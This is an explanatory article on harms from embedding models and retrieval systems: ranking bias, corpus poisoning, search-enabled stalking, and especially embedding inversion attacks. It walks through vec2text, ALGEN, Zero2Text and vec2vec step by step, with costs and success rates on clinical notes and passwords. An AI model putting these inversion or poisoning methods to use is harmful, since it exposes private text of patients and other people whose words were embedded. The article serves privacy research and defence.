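# Safety risks of embeddings, retrieval and other uses of language models that generate no text

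## How can a language model cause harm without writing anything?

An embedding model, or encoder, is a language model that turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of generating more text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a computer can find related documents by comparing the numbers, even when the documents share no words. Search engines, job sites and social feeds use these models to choose which few of millions of items a person will see. Chatbots and AI agents use them to fetch passages to work from. Because an embedding model writes no text, it can't insult anyone or explain how to make a poison. It can still cause harm if stored embeddings reveal private text or if a ranking puts the wrong item first.

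### From text to numbers

Most encoders start out as ordinary language models. The model usually takes in a text as tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token, and then merges these lists into one for the whole text, a step called pooling (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*). LinkedIn's engineers did this with LLaMA 3, a text-generating model from Meta, averaging its token lists to get one embedding for each member and one for each post (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025, *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*). *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of the chatbot type are increasingly replacing the older encoders modelled on BERT, a Google system built to analyse text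 rather than write it.

To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity. For a query q and a document d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the two vectors ("vector" is the mathematical name for such a list). The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors.

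In a two-dimensional example, a query is at (0.8, 0.6) and two documents are at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity. The first document scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936 and ranks above the second, which scores 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the gaps between scores can be much smaller. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) compared résumés with job descriptions and found that résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than those from a wrong one. A very small shift in score can therefore probably reorder people in a crowded list.

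A language model fresh from learning to predict words gives embeddings that compare rather poorly. The remedy is contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe for modern embedding models. The trainer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a web page's title and body. For each text x, the model also gets its partner y⁺ and a set of unrelated texts yᵢ⁻. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity known as the InfoNCE loss:

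L = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, usually the cosine, and τ (the "temperature") is a setting that magnifies differences between scores when it is small. In the example of the two documents above, let τ be 0.05. If the document at (0.96, 0.28) is the true partner and the other is the only unrelated text, the fraction is about 0.94 and the loss is 0.06, so training has little to correct. If the other document is the true partner instead, the loss is 2.78, and training pulls the embeddings of the query and its true partner together and pushes the wrong document's embedding away. After many millions of such corrections, the embeddings are arranged in a usable way.

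How close two items are in an embedding depends on what the trainer counts as belonging together. For LinkedIn's feed, a member and a post form a positive pair if the member lingered on the post, reacted, commented or shared it. Posts that the member saw and ignored serve as hard negatives. Closeness therefore means something like "people with this history tend to stop at posts like this", which isn't quite the same as similarity of meaning. Google trains RankEmbed, a model that helps to rank web results, on search logs and on quality scores from human raters, according to a US court opinion that Search Engine Journal quotes.

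LinkedIn also gives the encoder the author's name and the post's popularity along with the post's text. VentureBeat reports that the engineers had to sort view counts into percentile bands because the model had been processing a raw figure like 12,345 as ordinary text.

### One document through a search system

Free Law Project's *Semantic Search* (2025) is the fact sheet for the encoder used by CourtListener, a free case-law site. The encoder turns court opinions and search queries into lists of 768 numbers, which the site compares by cosine similarity. A label at the start of each text marks it as a document or a query.

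The opinion may exceed the embedding model's input limit, which Free Law Project (2025) says its developers had to plan around in training. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven embedding models. Six accept at most 512 tokens, and the largest accepts about 32,000. Most systems therefore cut long documents into chunks and embed each one separately. At 512 tokens per chunk, an opinion of 20,000 tokens becomes at least 40 chunks. A search can later return one chunk without the paragraph that qualified it.

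The embeddings then go into a vector database, which is built for fast similarity search. Each entry usually includes an identifier and often the chunk's original text. All of this happens before anyone searches. *LLMDistill4Ads* (2025), a paper on keyword recommendations at eBay, explains that embedding models encode queries and items separately, so a system can do the computationally intensive work on the items in advance.

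In dense retrieval, the system embeds a lawyer's question and looks for the nearest chunks. If the collection is small, it can compare the question with every entry. For a large collection, most companies use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which organises the vectors in advance so that each query searches only the regions likely to contain close matches. This is much faster, but it sometimes misses a chunk that a full comparison would have ranked near the top. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids such misses by using graphics processors to scan the whole index, at a scale of billions of entries, for each query.

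Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that takes the query and one retrieved passage together as a single input. It can pick up on details that separate embeddings lose, but it has to run again for every pair, so it is used only on a shortlist. LinkedIn reranks a shortlist of 250 results with a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. LinkedIn's software prompts the model to judge whether a candidate is relevant to the query, then turns the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word into a score, without generating any text. The same model also predicts whether the searcher will click or apply, and business rules determine the final order.

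In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever passes its top passages to a text-generating model, which uses them to write an answer. If the retriever misses a passage, the model won't get it from the retriever.

### Where these models run

Google Search is the largest publicly documented example. The Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, an exhibit in the US antitrust litigation over Google Search, describes RankEmbed as one of the company's primary ranking signals trained with language models. RankEmbed embeds the query and the page and takes the dot product of the two embeddings. According to the notes, it is extremely fast and does well on common queries but can do badly on rare ones. Google combines it with many other signals (it has more than 100 raw ones), so embedding similarity alone does not determine the results. Google also supplies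 passages to its Gemini app through FastSearch, a product the notes cite as a demonstration of RankEmbed's quality.

LinkedIn has published more detail about its systems than most companies. Its feed reaches more than 1.3 billion members, and the company published its account of the rebuilt system on March 12, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). For suggested posts, the retriever that Ramanujam and colleagues describe picks 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds, and does so several thousand times a second. The load is heavier in job search, where the ranking system must score about 3.15 million items per second, according to *MixLM* (2025). People search covers hundreds of millions of profiles.

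Other uses leave fewer public traces. Zhang and colleagues list text classification, the detection of duplicate content and memory for language models, where a system searches a store of its earlier notes, but they give no usage figures. Download counts are a rough substitute. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of mid-year figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the same model ranked first among the 3,000 most downloaded in July 2026, with 9.1% of their downloads. One company's servers may download the same files many times, so these figures can't be converted into a number of users. But they suggest that a great deal of software depends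 on this model, although it had 5,156 "likes" and most people have never heard of it.

### What takes the place of a harmful answer

An encoder or a reranker can cause harm through a leaked vector, a changed ranking, an unequal score, or a search that lets someone find a document or person, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm through the text it writes. The four non-text harms differ a good deal in who gets hurt and how much access the culprit needs.

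A leaked vector harms the people who wrote the underlying text or who appear in it, such as a patient in a clinical note. The attacker could be an outsider, a dishonest administrator or a firm that hosts the database for others. If the database also holds the original text, the attacker can simply read it. Jha and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker has only vectors from an unknown model, cannot query that model, and knows little more than that the documents are in English. They translated such vectors into the space of a model they did control and recovered information such as the topic of an email. With suitable tools, an attacker may also recover something close to the original wording, which is called embedding inversion.

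Changed rankings harm searchers, who get the wrong document, and writers, whose better documents go unseen. This problem is older than embeddings. Google didn't write the pages in its search results, but its ranking determined who read them. Nayak recalled reports that Google had returned a Holocaust denier as the top link for a query asking whether the Holocaust occurred, and described how advertisers built large sites of useless pages to exploit a ranking signal based on links.

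The operator of a search engine can change a ranking with a setting, but an outsider needs some way to add a document to the collection. On the open web that means publishing a page, and in a company it may mean editing the internal wiki. It is harder to write the document so that its embedding is close to those of chosen queries, a technique known as corpus poisoning. Li and colleagues found that planted passages were a threat when the attacker had the model's internals, but largely failed when the attacker had no access and had to craft them using a different model. Anyone can download the internals of a popular open model, so much of this protection depends on the attacker not knowing which model the target runs.

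Unequal scores can cause harm without an attacker. An employer who uses a standard encoder to sort applications, with only an ordinary customer's access, may harm applicants without meaning to. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this kind of screening and found that the name at the top of a résumé could affect whether it was selected.

A search that works exactly as designed can also cause harm. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments" as a typical LinkedIn query. The system grades a profile on each part of the description, and the profile has to satisfy every part that the searcher treats as essential. This is very useful to a recruiter, but it would be just as useful to someone looking for a former partner who has moved to another city and doesn't want to be found, because the searcher can describe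 the person without knowing their current employer or address. The searcher needs an account on a site like LinkedIn or, for any other collection of texts, a copy of the texts and a free encoder.

### Why the affected person sees nothing

When a language model ranks people, those it ranks low usually don't see the ranking, because it goes to someone else. This makes the harm harder to point to than defamation by a chatbot, which leaves a sentence the victim can cite. In hiring, for example, the recruiter sees the shortlist, but a rejected applicant gets only a rejection email or no reply, and can't know whether a differently worded résumé would have scored higher.

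The early cut in these pipelines makes this worse. If LinkedIn's retriever picks 2,000 posts for a member, the post ranked 2,001st never reaches the stage where a larger model might have rated it higher. Its author sees a low view count, which a dull post would also get. People in a leaked database may not know that anyone had embedded their words, and a person found through a search will seldom learn what the searcher typed.

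Seeing the numbers wouldn't help much, because the 768 values in an embedding have no labels and a score of 0.80 comes with no reasons to dispute. Outside checks are also scarce. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that most AI résumé-screening tools are proprietary and closed to external review. LinkedIn states that its feed models use professional signals and "never demographic attributes", and that it regularly audits them for equal treatment. However, Ramanujam and colleagues list the member's name among the inputs to the retrieval model, and a name is often a clue to gender and ethnicity. The company may have changed those inputs since, and a name in the input doesn't prove an unequal outcome, but members have no way to check.

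These companies do have a kind of explanation internally. During the January 2025 call, Nayak typed "james allan umass", the name of an expert on the call, into Google and opened an internal debugging window. It showed the ten results with their scores on each top-level signal and a final total. An ordinary site owner who has lost half their traffic cannot open that window, and the public version of the notes leaves out the names of several signals.

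## Can the original text be recovered from its embedding?

A language model trained for the job can often recover the original text from its embedding, at least when the text is short. Under favourable conditions, researchers have recovered passages of 32 tokens (about 25 words) exactly more than nine times in ten. The rate drops steeply for longer texts and for attackers with less data, but even a partial recovery may reveal a patient's name. Many companies nevertheless treat stored embeddings as a safe substitute for the text, because people can't read the numbers.

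### How much text fits in a vector

An embedding of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs about 480 bits, and the embedding has roughly 51 times that many. It could hold about 1,640 tokens, more than three chunks of 512 tokens. Real sentences are much more predictable than random strings of tokens, so 480 bits is an overestimate.

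The vector's size therefore doesn't rule out recovery or prove that it's possible. The encoder might give two different texts the same vector, or vectors so close that rounding hides the difference, and then no method could tell which text was encoded. Contrastive training makes this somewhat more likely because it moves the vectors of related texts closer together.

Even if every text had its own vector, recovering the text from the vector could be too hard. A cryptographic hash, the kind of function websites use to store passwords, can have a 512-bit output. That is enough to hold the 480 bits of a 32-token text, yet nobody knows a practical way to compute the input from the output. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to try.

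However, unlike a hash function, an encoder gives similar texts similar vectors, so an attacker who can embed guesses can tell when the guesses are getting closer to the original. Changing one letter of a text changes its hash completely, so a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

### From loose words to whole sentences

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered over half of the words in a text from its embedding, but not their order, according to *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which is designed to recover the full text in the right order. Most later researchers build on vec2text or compare their methods with it.

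The attacker in this scenario has a stolen embedding e and can submit texts to the encoder φ that produced it, without seeing the encoder's internals. The goal is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Since nobody can search through all texts, the attacker trains two models to make good guesses. The procedure goes like this:

1. The attacker embeds a large number of public texts with the same encoder and trains a first model to write a text when given its vector.
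2. This model receives the stolen vector and writes a first guess.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder and compares its embedding with the stolen one.
4. A second model, the corrector, receives the stolen vector, the vector of the guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. From these it writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, for up to 50 rounds.

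Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original's. The second guess had the right year and profession but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly, with a similarity of 1.00.

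Researchers score such reconstructions in several ways. Exact match is the share of texts recovered perfectly. Token F1 measures how many tokens the reconstruction and the original have in common, ignoring order, while BLEU measures how many short runs of words they share. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. These four scores run from 0 to 100 here. Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the two texts instead of their words.

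The main experiment used GTR-base, a freely available encoder, and training data of 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The first guess was never exactly right and had a BLEU score of 31.9. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of the texts matched exactly. Morris and colleagues raised this to 92% by adding a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round and discards those whose embeddings are furthest from the target. Song and Raghunathan's older approach reached a token F1 of 51 on the same data, compared with 99 for vec2text with the beam search.

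Most of the gain comes from checking the guesses against the encoder. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess, it got 4.2% of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, while the ordinary version got 52.0%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% exact matches after 20 rounds and starting from the trained first guess gave 51.6%. The researchers also looked for different texts with nearly identical embeddings and found no sign that these made recovery harder. So at 32 tokens, neither of the two obstacles from the capacity argument seems to protect the text.

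The attack isn't expensive. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's paid service cost $35 at 2023 prices. Training the slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

Morris and colleagues then tried the attack on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The original release has no patient names, so they used a version with fake names inserted, kept only notes with at least one name, and cut each to 32 tokens. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly. It also recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, although it was trained on Wikipedia, not medical records. Without the correction rounds, it recovered 10.8% of full names.

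### What the reproduction confirmed

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, set out to check the 92% figure because it was so much better than earlier results. With the released GTR-base model and 1,000 texts, they got 94% exact matches. They didn't train new attack models, so their result confirms that the released ones work, but not that training new ones the same way would work equally well.

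The results for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 are harder to judge. Morris and colleagues reported exact matches for 60.9% of 32-token texts and 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. In their reproduction, Seputis and Langerak got 8.1% on the longer texts but only 4.8% on the 32-token texts. However, Morris and colleagues never released the model they had trained for 32 tokens, so the reproduction had to use one trained for texts of up to 128 tokens. The 60.9% figure is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted.

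Seputis and Langerak conclude that the attack models are sensitive to text length and do best near the length they were trained on. Length can't be the full explanation, because in another of their tests the same 128-token model scored a BLEU of 95.1 on Quora questions, which average under 16 tokens. Perhaps the model struggles with truncated text, since a web passage cut off after 32 tokens often stops mid-sentence, while a Quora question is complete.

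The reproduction was often less successful than the original on unfamiliar kinds of text. BLEU fell from the reported 22.8 to 8.6 on biomedical texts and from 32.7 to 14.7 on one set of Wikipedia passages, but rose from 44.9 to 54.8 on a collection about climate claims. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used attack models with more training and, for some collections, as few as 90 test texts. I trust the general pattern in these tests more than any single number.

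### Commercial encoders in 2026

OpenAI's ada-002 is now an old model. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text on its successor, text-embedding-3-small, and on mistral-embed from the French company Mistral, with GTR-base as a reference. They trained a new pair of attack models for each encoder on web passages of up to 128 tokens. They then tested the attack on 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-line search query. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

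| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These figures come from a weaker attack than the 92% did, so they are not evidence that embeddings have become safer. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia texts from GTR-base embeddings, and the figure here for the same encoder on Wikipedia is 9.0%. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction without beam search, while the older experiment had 50 rounds with it. They also trained their attack models on web passages, not on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test texts.

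The older study's results for ada-002 are a somewhat fairer comparison because those attack models were also trained on web passages. Without the beam search, Morris and colleagues recovered 15.0% of 32-token texts after 20 rounds. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 14.4% to 47.4% of their prose from text-embedding-3-small in five rounds or fewer. Because the texts differ, these results don't show that the newer model leaks more, but they give little reason to think it leaks less.

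The health figures come from chatbot requests that contain a word such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not from medical records. Many requests probably start in the same few ways ("What are the symptoms of..."), so a language model could guess part of the text without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled or missing embeddings, which would have shown how much the model was guessing. They also trained each attack model only once, so a gap of one or two percentage points between encoders may be due to chance.

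### Attacks that need less

Vec2text requires a separate pair of attack models for each encoder, millions of texts embedded with that encoder, and continued access to it during the attack. Later methods drop one or more of these requirements. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues trained a surrogate model to imitate the encoder, so the attacker no longer had to query the real one. According to Chen and colleagues, this method still needed about 8,000 leaked texts with their embeddings.

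#### Aligning two vector spaces

Chen and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 or fewer with ALGEN, short for alignment and generation. The attacker first trains a text generator on embeddings of 150,000 public texts, made with the attacker's own encoder. This took three hours on one graphics processor and doesn't involve the victim. The generator can't decode the stolen vectors, because they come from a different encoder whose numbers have different meanings. The attacker needs a way to convert them into the first encoder's space.

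Suppose the attacker has a few texts together with their stolen vectors. They stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix E_V, embed the same texts with their own encoder, and stack the results as E_A. They then look for the matrix W that makes E_V·W as close as possible to E_A, measured by the sum of the squared errors. The solution is the standard one for least squares:

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

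The attacker can then multiply every other stolen vector by W to get a vector that the generator can turn into text. This step is a single calculation that a laptop can do, and it requires no training.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. The generator scored only 54 on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, so the conversion lost only about 13 points, and much of the remaining error comes from the generator. With 30 pairs, ALGEN scored above 20. Chen and colleagues also describe the attack as partly successful with a single pair, which seems generous because it scored about 10 and random vectors scored 7.

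The text-embedding pairs may come from a leak, but an attacker who can query the encoder can make them by embedding public sentences. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN's attacker as having a few leaked vectors, no matching texts, and access to the encoder.

#### Searching without training

Zero-shot methods don't need a trained inversion model. An ordinary language model generates possible texts, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. But a naive search would need an enormous number of queries to the encoder.

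*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of queries to the victim's encoder by combining the search with the alignment idea from ALGEN. It builds a text one token at a time. At each step, a small language model proposes up to 1,000 continuations, and the attacker embeds them with their own encoder. The attacker then uses a conversion matrix to predict what the victim's encoder would return for each. They send only the most promising continuations to the victim's encoder, about 50 near the start and fewer later, and use the returned embeddings to recalculate the matrix. The ten best candidates, judged on both fluency and closeness to the stolen vector, go on to the next step. Because the matrix is fitted afresh for each stolen vector, the attacker doesn't have to know in advance what the text is about.

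On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of 26.1, against 14.8 for ALGEN. One test passage was about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction named BACnet and got the subject right, but its sentences differed from the original. Vec2text scored only about 9, but Kim and colleagues had limited the rival methods to 1,000 training texts, and vec2text is normally trained on millions. The comparison shows that Zero2Text is better for an attacker without much data, but it doesn't measure how well vec2text does with its usual amount of training data.

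Zero2Text needed an average of 2,180 queries per text. The queries were mostly short, so at the 2023 price quoted by Morris and colleagues, they would cost about a seventh of a cent per text. For a database with a million entries, that comes to around $1,400 and 2.2 billion queries. A serious attacker could afford this, but a provider might well notice the traffic. If the victim used an openly available encoder, the attacker can run it on their own machine, where the provider can't see the queries.

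#### Filling in all the words at once

Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed the need to query the victim's encoder during the attack. A masked diffusion model starts from 32 blanks and fills them in parallel, with the stolen vector steering each layer. It needs eight passes and never embeds its own output. The attacker still needs the victim's encoder beforehand to embed 2 million training texts. Xiao works at Jina AI, which makes one of the three encoders tested.

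Xiao's online announcement led with a token accuracy of 81.3%, but the revised paper explains that this was measured on the training data and does not show how the method performs on new texts. The paper's best rate of exact recovery is 13.1%. When Xiao tried the method on a sentence in ten languages, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the encoder and how the blanks were filled in. The vector clearly contributes something, because a language model without it got only 2.1% of tokens right. But the method cannot detect a wrong guess, and Xiao blames this for the gap with vec2text.

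The table compares the four methods. Their results come from different texts and different measures, so they can't be read as a ranking.

| Method | Data needed beforehand | Queries to the victim's encoder during the attack | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text (Morris and colleagues) | 5 million texts embedded with the victim's encoder | In every round of correction | 92% exact at 32 tokens (GTR-base) |
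| ALGEN (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 texts with their vectors, and 150,000 public texts | None | ROUGE-L of about 41 (OpenAI encoders) |
| Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues) | None | About 2,180 per text | ROUGE-L of about 26 (OpenAI encoders) |
| Masked diffusion (Xiao) | 2 million texts embedded with the victim's encoder | None | 13.1% exact at 32 tokens |

*Embedding Inference Attack* surveys the known reconstruction attacks and finds that, besides the stolen vectors, all of them need either access to the encoder or some leaked texts with their vectors. Jha and colleagues' method of translating between unknown vector spaces needs neither, but it doesn't reconstruct the text in full. Access to the encoder may not be hard to get in practice. As Morris and colleagues point out, many databases use one of a few large models, so an attacker who has to guess the encoder has few to try.

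### Longer texts, unfamiliar subjects and code

An attacker recovers less of a longer text. Morris and colleagues ran vec2text on collections with different average text lengths from BEIR, a widely used set of search benchmarks. The BLEU score was 95.5 on Quora questions averaging 16 tokens, 59.6 on web passages averaging 72 tokens, and 14.5 on news articles cut to 128 tokens.

Exact matches become rarer as texts get longer, partly because every token must be right. If an attack gets each token right with a probability of 99%, and mistakes are independent, it recovers 0.99³² ≈ 72% of 32-token texts perfectly but only 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28% of 128-token texts. On 81-token texts embedded with ada-002, vec2text had only 8.0% exact matches, but its token F1 was 84, so it recovered most of the words and a reader would probably have understood the passage.

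It is unclear whether this holds at the lengths search systems use. Morris and colleagues did not go beyond 128 tokens, and newer attacks have mostly targeted texts of around 32. The capacity calculation puts a 512-token chunk of a court opinion at about 7,700 bits, which would fit in the vector. My guess is that an attacker would recover the subject and some of the names from such a chunk but very few complete paragraphs, though better attacks may prove this wrong.

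Subject matter also affects how well text can be recovered. Two of the BEIR collections both average about 95 tokens, yet vec2text scored 46.6 on one and 32.7 on the other. When Chen and colleagues used ALGEN to attack web passages, it scored about 25% lower with a generator trained on another collection than with one trained on similar passages. Zero2Text has no training data that could differ from the target, and it scored 25.6 on both biomedical papers and general web text when the encoder was text-embedding-3-small. But ALGEN may still be the better choice for an attacker who already has leaked pairs from the target's subject area.

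Reconstruction scores are lower when the original text is in a different language from the generator's output, but the text is not necessarily safer. Chen and colleagues used an English generator on the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon, and it produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The ROUGE-L score for this output is very low because the words don't match, but an English-speaking attacker would find it more useful than the original French.

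Code had the lowest recovery rates in Elaasar and Lopes's test, at 6.0% to 9.8%. One wrong bracket spoils an exact match, and the attack models were trained on web prose. The snippets were one or two lines long, so the result may not apply to whole files. Secrets inside code may still be at risk. Seputis and Langerak embedded real passwords from a 2015 leak, each on its own, and ran the attack model for ada-002 on the vectors. Without training on passwords, it recovered 36% of the easy ones exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. None of these studies tested passwords surrounded by other text, as they usually would be in a real database.

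### The exact wording and the sensitive fact

An attacker can often learn private information without recovering the exact words. If a stored message reads "Maria has her first chemotherapy session on Tuesday", a reconstruction that says Thursday fails an exact-match test but still reveals that Maria has cancer. A bank account number reconstructed with one wrong digit, however, is useless to a thief, even though it scores close to perfect on similarity measures.

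The clinical notes are the clearest real example of the first kind. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes word for word, but it recovered 89% of the full names. One close reconstruction changed a patient's name from "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" and scrambled some abbreviations, but still showed that an infant remained on a breathing tube. Anyone with a list of the hospital's patients could correct the surname. The attack was worst at recovering specialised medical vocabulary, so in some notes it would recover the name but miss the diagnosis.

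ALGEN recovers such details less well than its overall scores suggest. Chen and colleagues compared the names, places, dates and numbers in the reconstructions with those in the originals. On OpenAI embeddings, the F1 score was 22 across all categories, 34 for organisations, 14 for dates and 0 for times of day. An attacker with a thousand leaked pairs of texts and embeddings would therefore often learn what a text is about, and sometimes which organisation it mentions, but rarely when something happened.

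There are no equivalent figures for the newest commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes report high scores for similarity of meaning, above 87 out of 100 for every type of prose, but they did not count how many names, numbers or other sensitive details were recovered. That can't be inferred from the similarity scores. In the Nabo Gass example, the second guess had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original but still had the wrong birthday and the wrong town.

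An attacker with access to the encoder can also check each finished reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector, an advantage that average scores don't show. If the two vectors are identical, the text is almost certainly right, so an attacker who recovers only 8% of a database exactly can still tell which 8% to trust. An attacker without the encoder can't make this check. A language model writes fluent sentences whether or not it has decoded the vector correctly, so the attacker could end up with a convincing but false medical history.

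## What does a leaked vector database give away?

A leaked vector database often gives away the documents themselves, because many companies store the original text next to each embedding. Recovering text is harder for a thief who gets only the vectors, especially without knowing which encoder produced them. Researchers have shown that the thief can still learn something about the texts, but how much depends heavily on the encoder and the subject matter. In the leaks that security companies have reported so far, someone had simply left a database open on the internet, and anyone who found it could read the text.

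### Vectors from an unknown encoder

Vec2vec, a method developed by Jha and colleagues, translates vectors from an unknown encoder. To use it, a thief needs a large number of stolen vectors and a different encoder of their own.

Without the original encoder, a thief can't make use of the stolen vectors at first, because two unrelated encoders give the same text vectors whose cosine similarity is close to 0. However, texts that are close together in one encoder tend to be close together in another. If one encoder places a note about diabetes near a note about insulin and far from a football report, another will probably do the same. Matching the two sets of vectors is a bit like lining up two maps of the same country when one is rotated and has no place names, since the distances between the towns are enough to identify them.

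Vec2vec does this with several small neural networks. An input adapter, A₁, converts a stolen vector u into a shared latent space, a set of intermediate coordinates that belongs to neither encoder. A shared network, T, processes the result, and an output adapter, B₂, converts it into the space of the thief's own encoder:

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

A second pair of adapters translates in the other direction, F₂(v) = B₁(T(A₂(v))). The thief has no correct translations to learn from, so the training uses four indirect tests, each with its own loss:

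- The adversarial loss comes from a contest. A separate network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. A similar contest in the latent space pushes the vectors from the two encoders to look alike there.
- The reconstruction loss checks that a vector survives a trip into the latent space and straight back. It is the squared distance ‖B₁(T(A₁(u))) − u‖².
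- The cycle-consistency loss checks that a vector survives translation into the other encoder's space and back again: ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖².
- The vector space preservation loss penalises changes in the dot products between pairs of texts, so that texts that were close together stay close together.

The first three tests would not be enough because they could miss a translator that swapped subjects, turning the vector of every recipe into a plausible vector for a football report and vice versa. Its output could fool the other network, and it would also pass the reconstruction and cycle tests if translating back reversed the swap. The fourth test makes such a swap harder because the vectors of recipes and football reports lie at different distances from those of other texts.

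### Wikipedia passages and hospital notes

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They embedded one million passages with the first encoder and one million others with the second. To test a translator, they ranked 8,192 real vectors by similarity to each translated vector. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translated vectors for which the real vector of the same text ranked first. A random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries.

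On new passages from the same collection, top-1 accuracy was between 82% and 100% for all 20 combinations of five text encoders. The table shows five of these combinations, with further tests on 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records from the MIMIC hospital data. The last column gives accuracy on patient records when the raw vectors are compared without translation.

| Unknown encoder → thief's encoder | Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Patient records | Patient records, untranslated |
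|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| GTR → GTE | 93% | 96% | 12% | 0% |
| GTR → E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| GTE → Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE → E5 | 99% | 91% | 54% | 98% |

GTE, Stella and E5 all build on BERT, and their raw vectors are already similar enough to compare directly. The perfect score for GTE and Stella is therefore little evidence of how well vec2vec works, and between GTE and E5 its translation made matching worse. The results for unrelated encoders such as Granite and GTR are more impressive, since their raw vectors almost never match.

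Despite the drop from 84% to 1% for GTR and E5, the average cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the correct ones hardly changed, from 0.83 on Wikipedia passages to 0.82 on patient records. Hospital notes probably resemble one another so much that a small error puts hundreds of wrong notes ahead of the right one. The right note came 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. A thief could probably tell that the vector came from a hospital note, but not which one.

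This test differs somewhat from a real theft. The translators were trained on Wikipedia passages embedded with both encoders, but someone who stole only a hospital's vectors would have to train on those vectors and on public medical texts embedded with the other encoder. The experiments don't show whether that would work better or worse. It could work better because the translator would learn from the kind of vectors it has to translate, or worse because public medical texts are not much like a nurse's notes.

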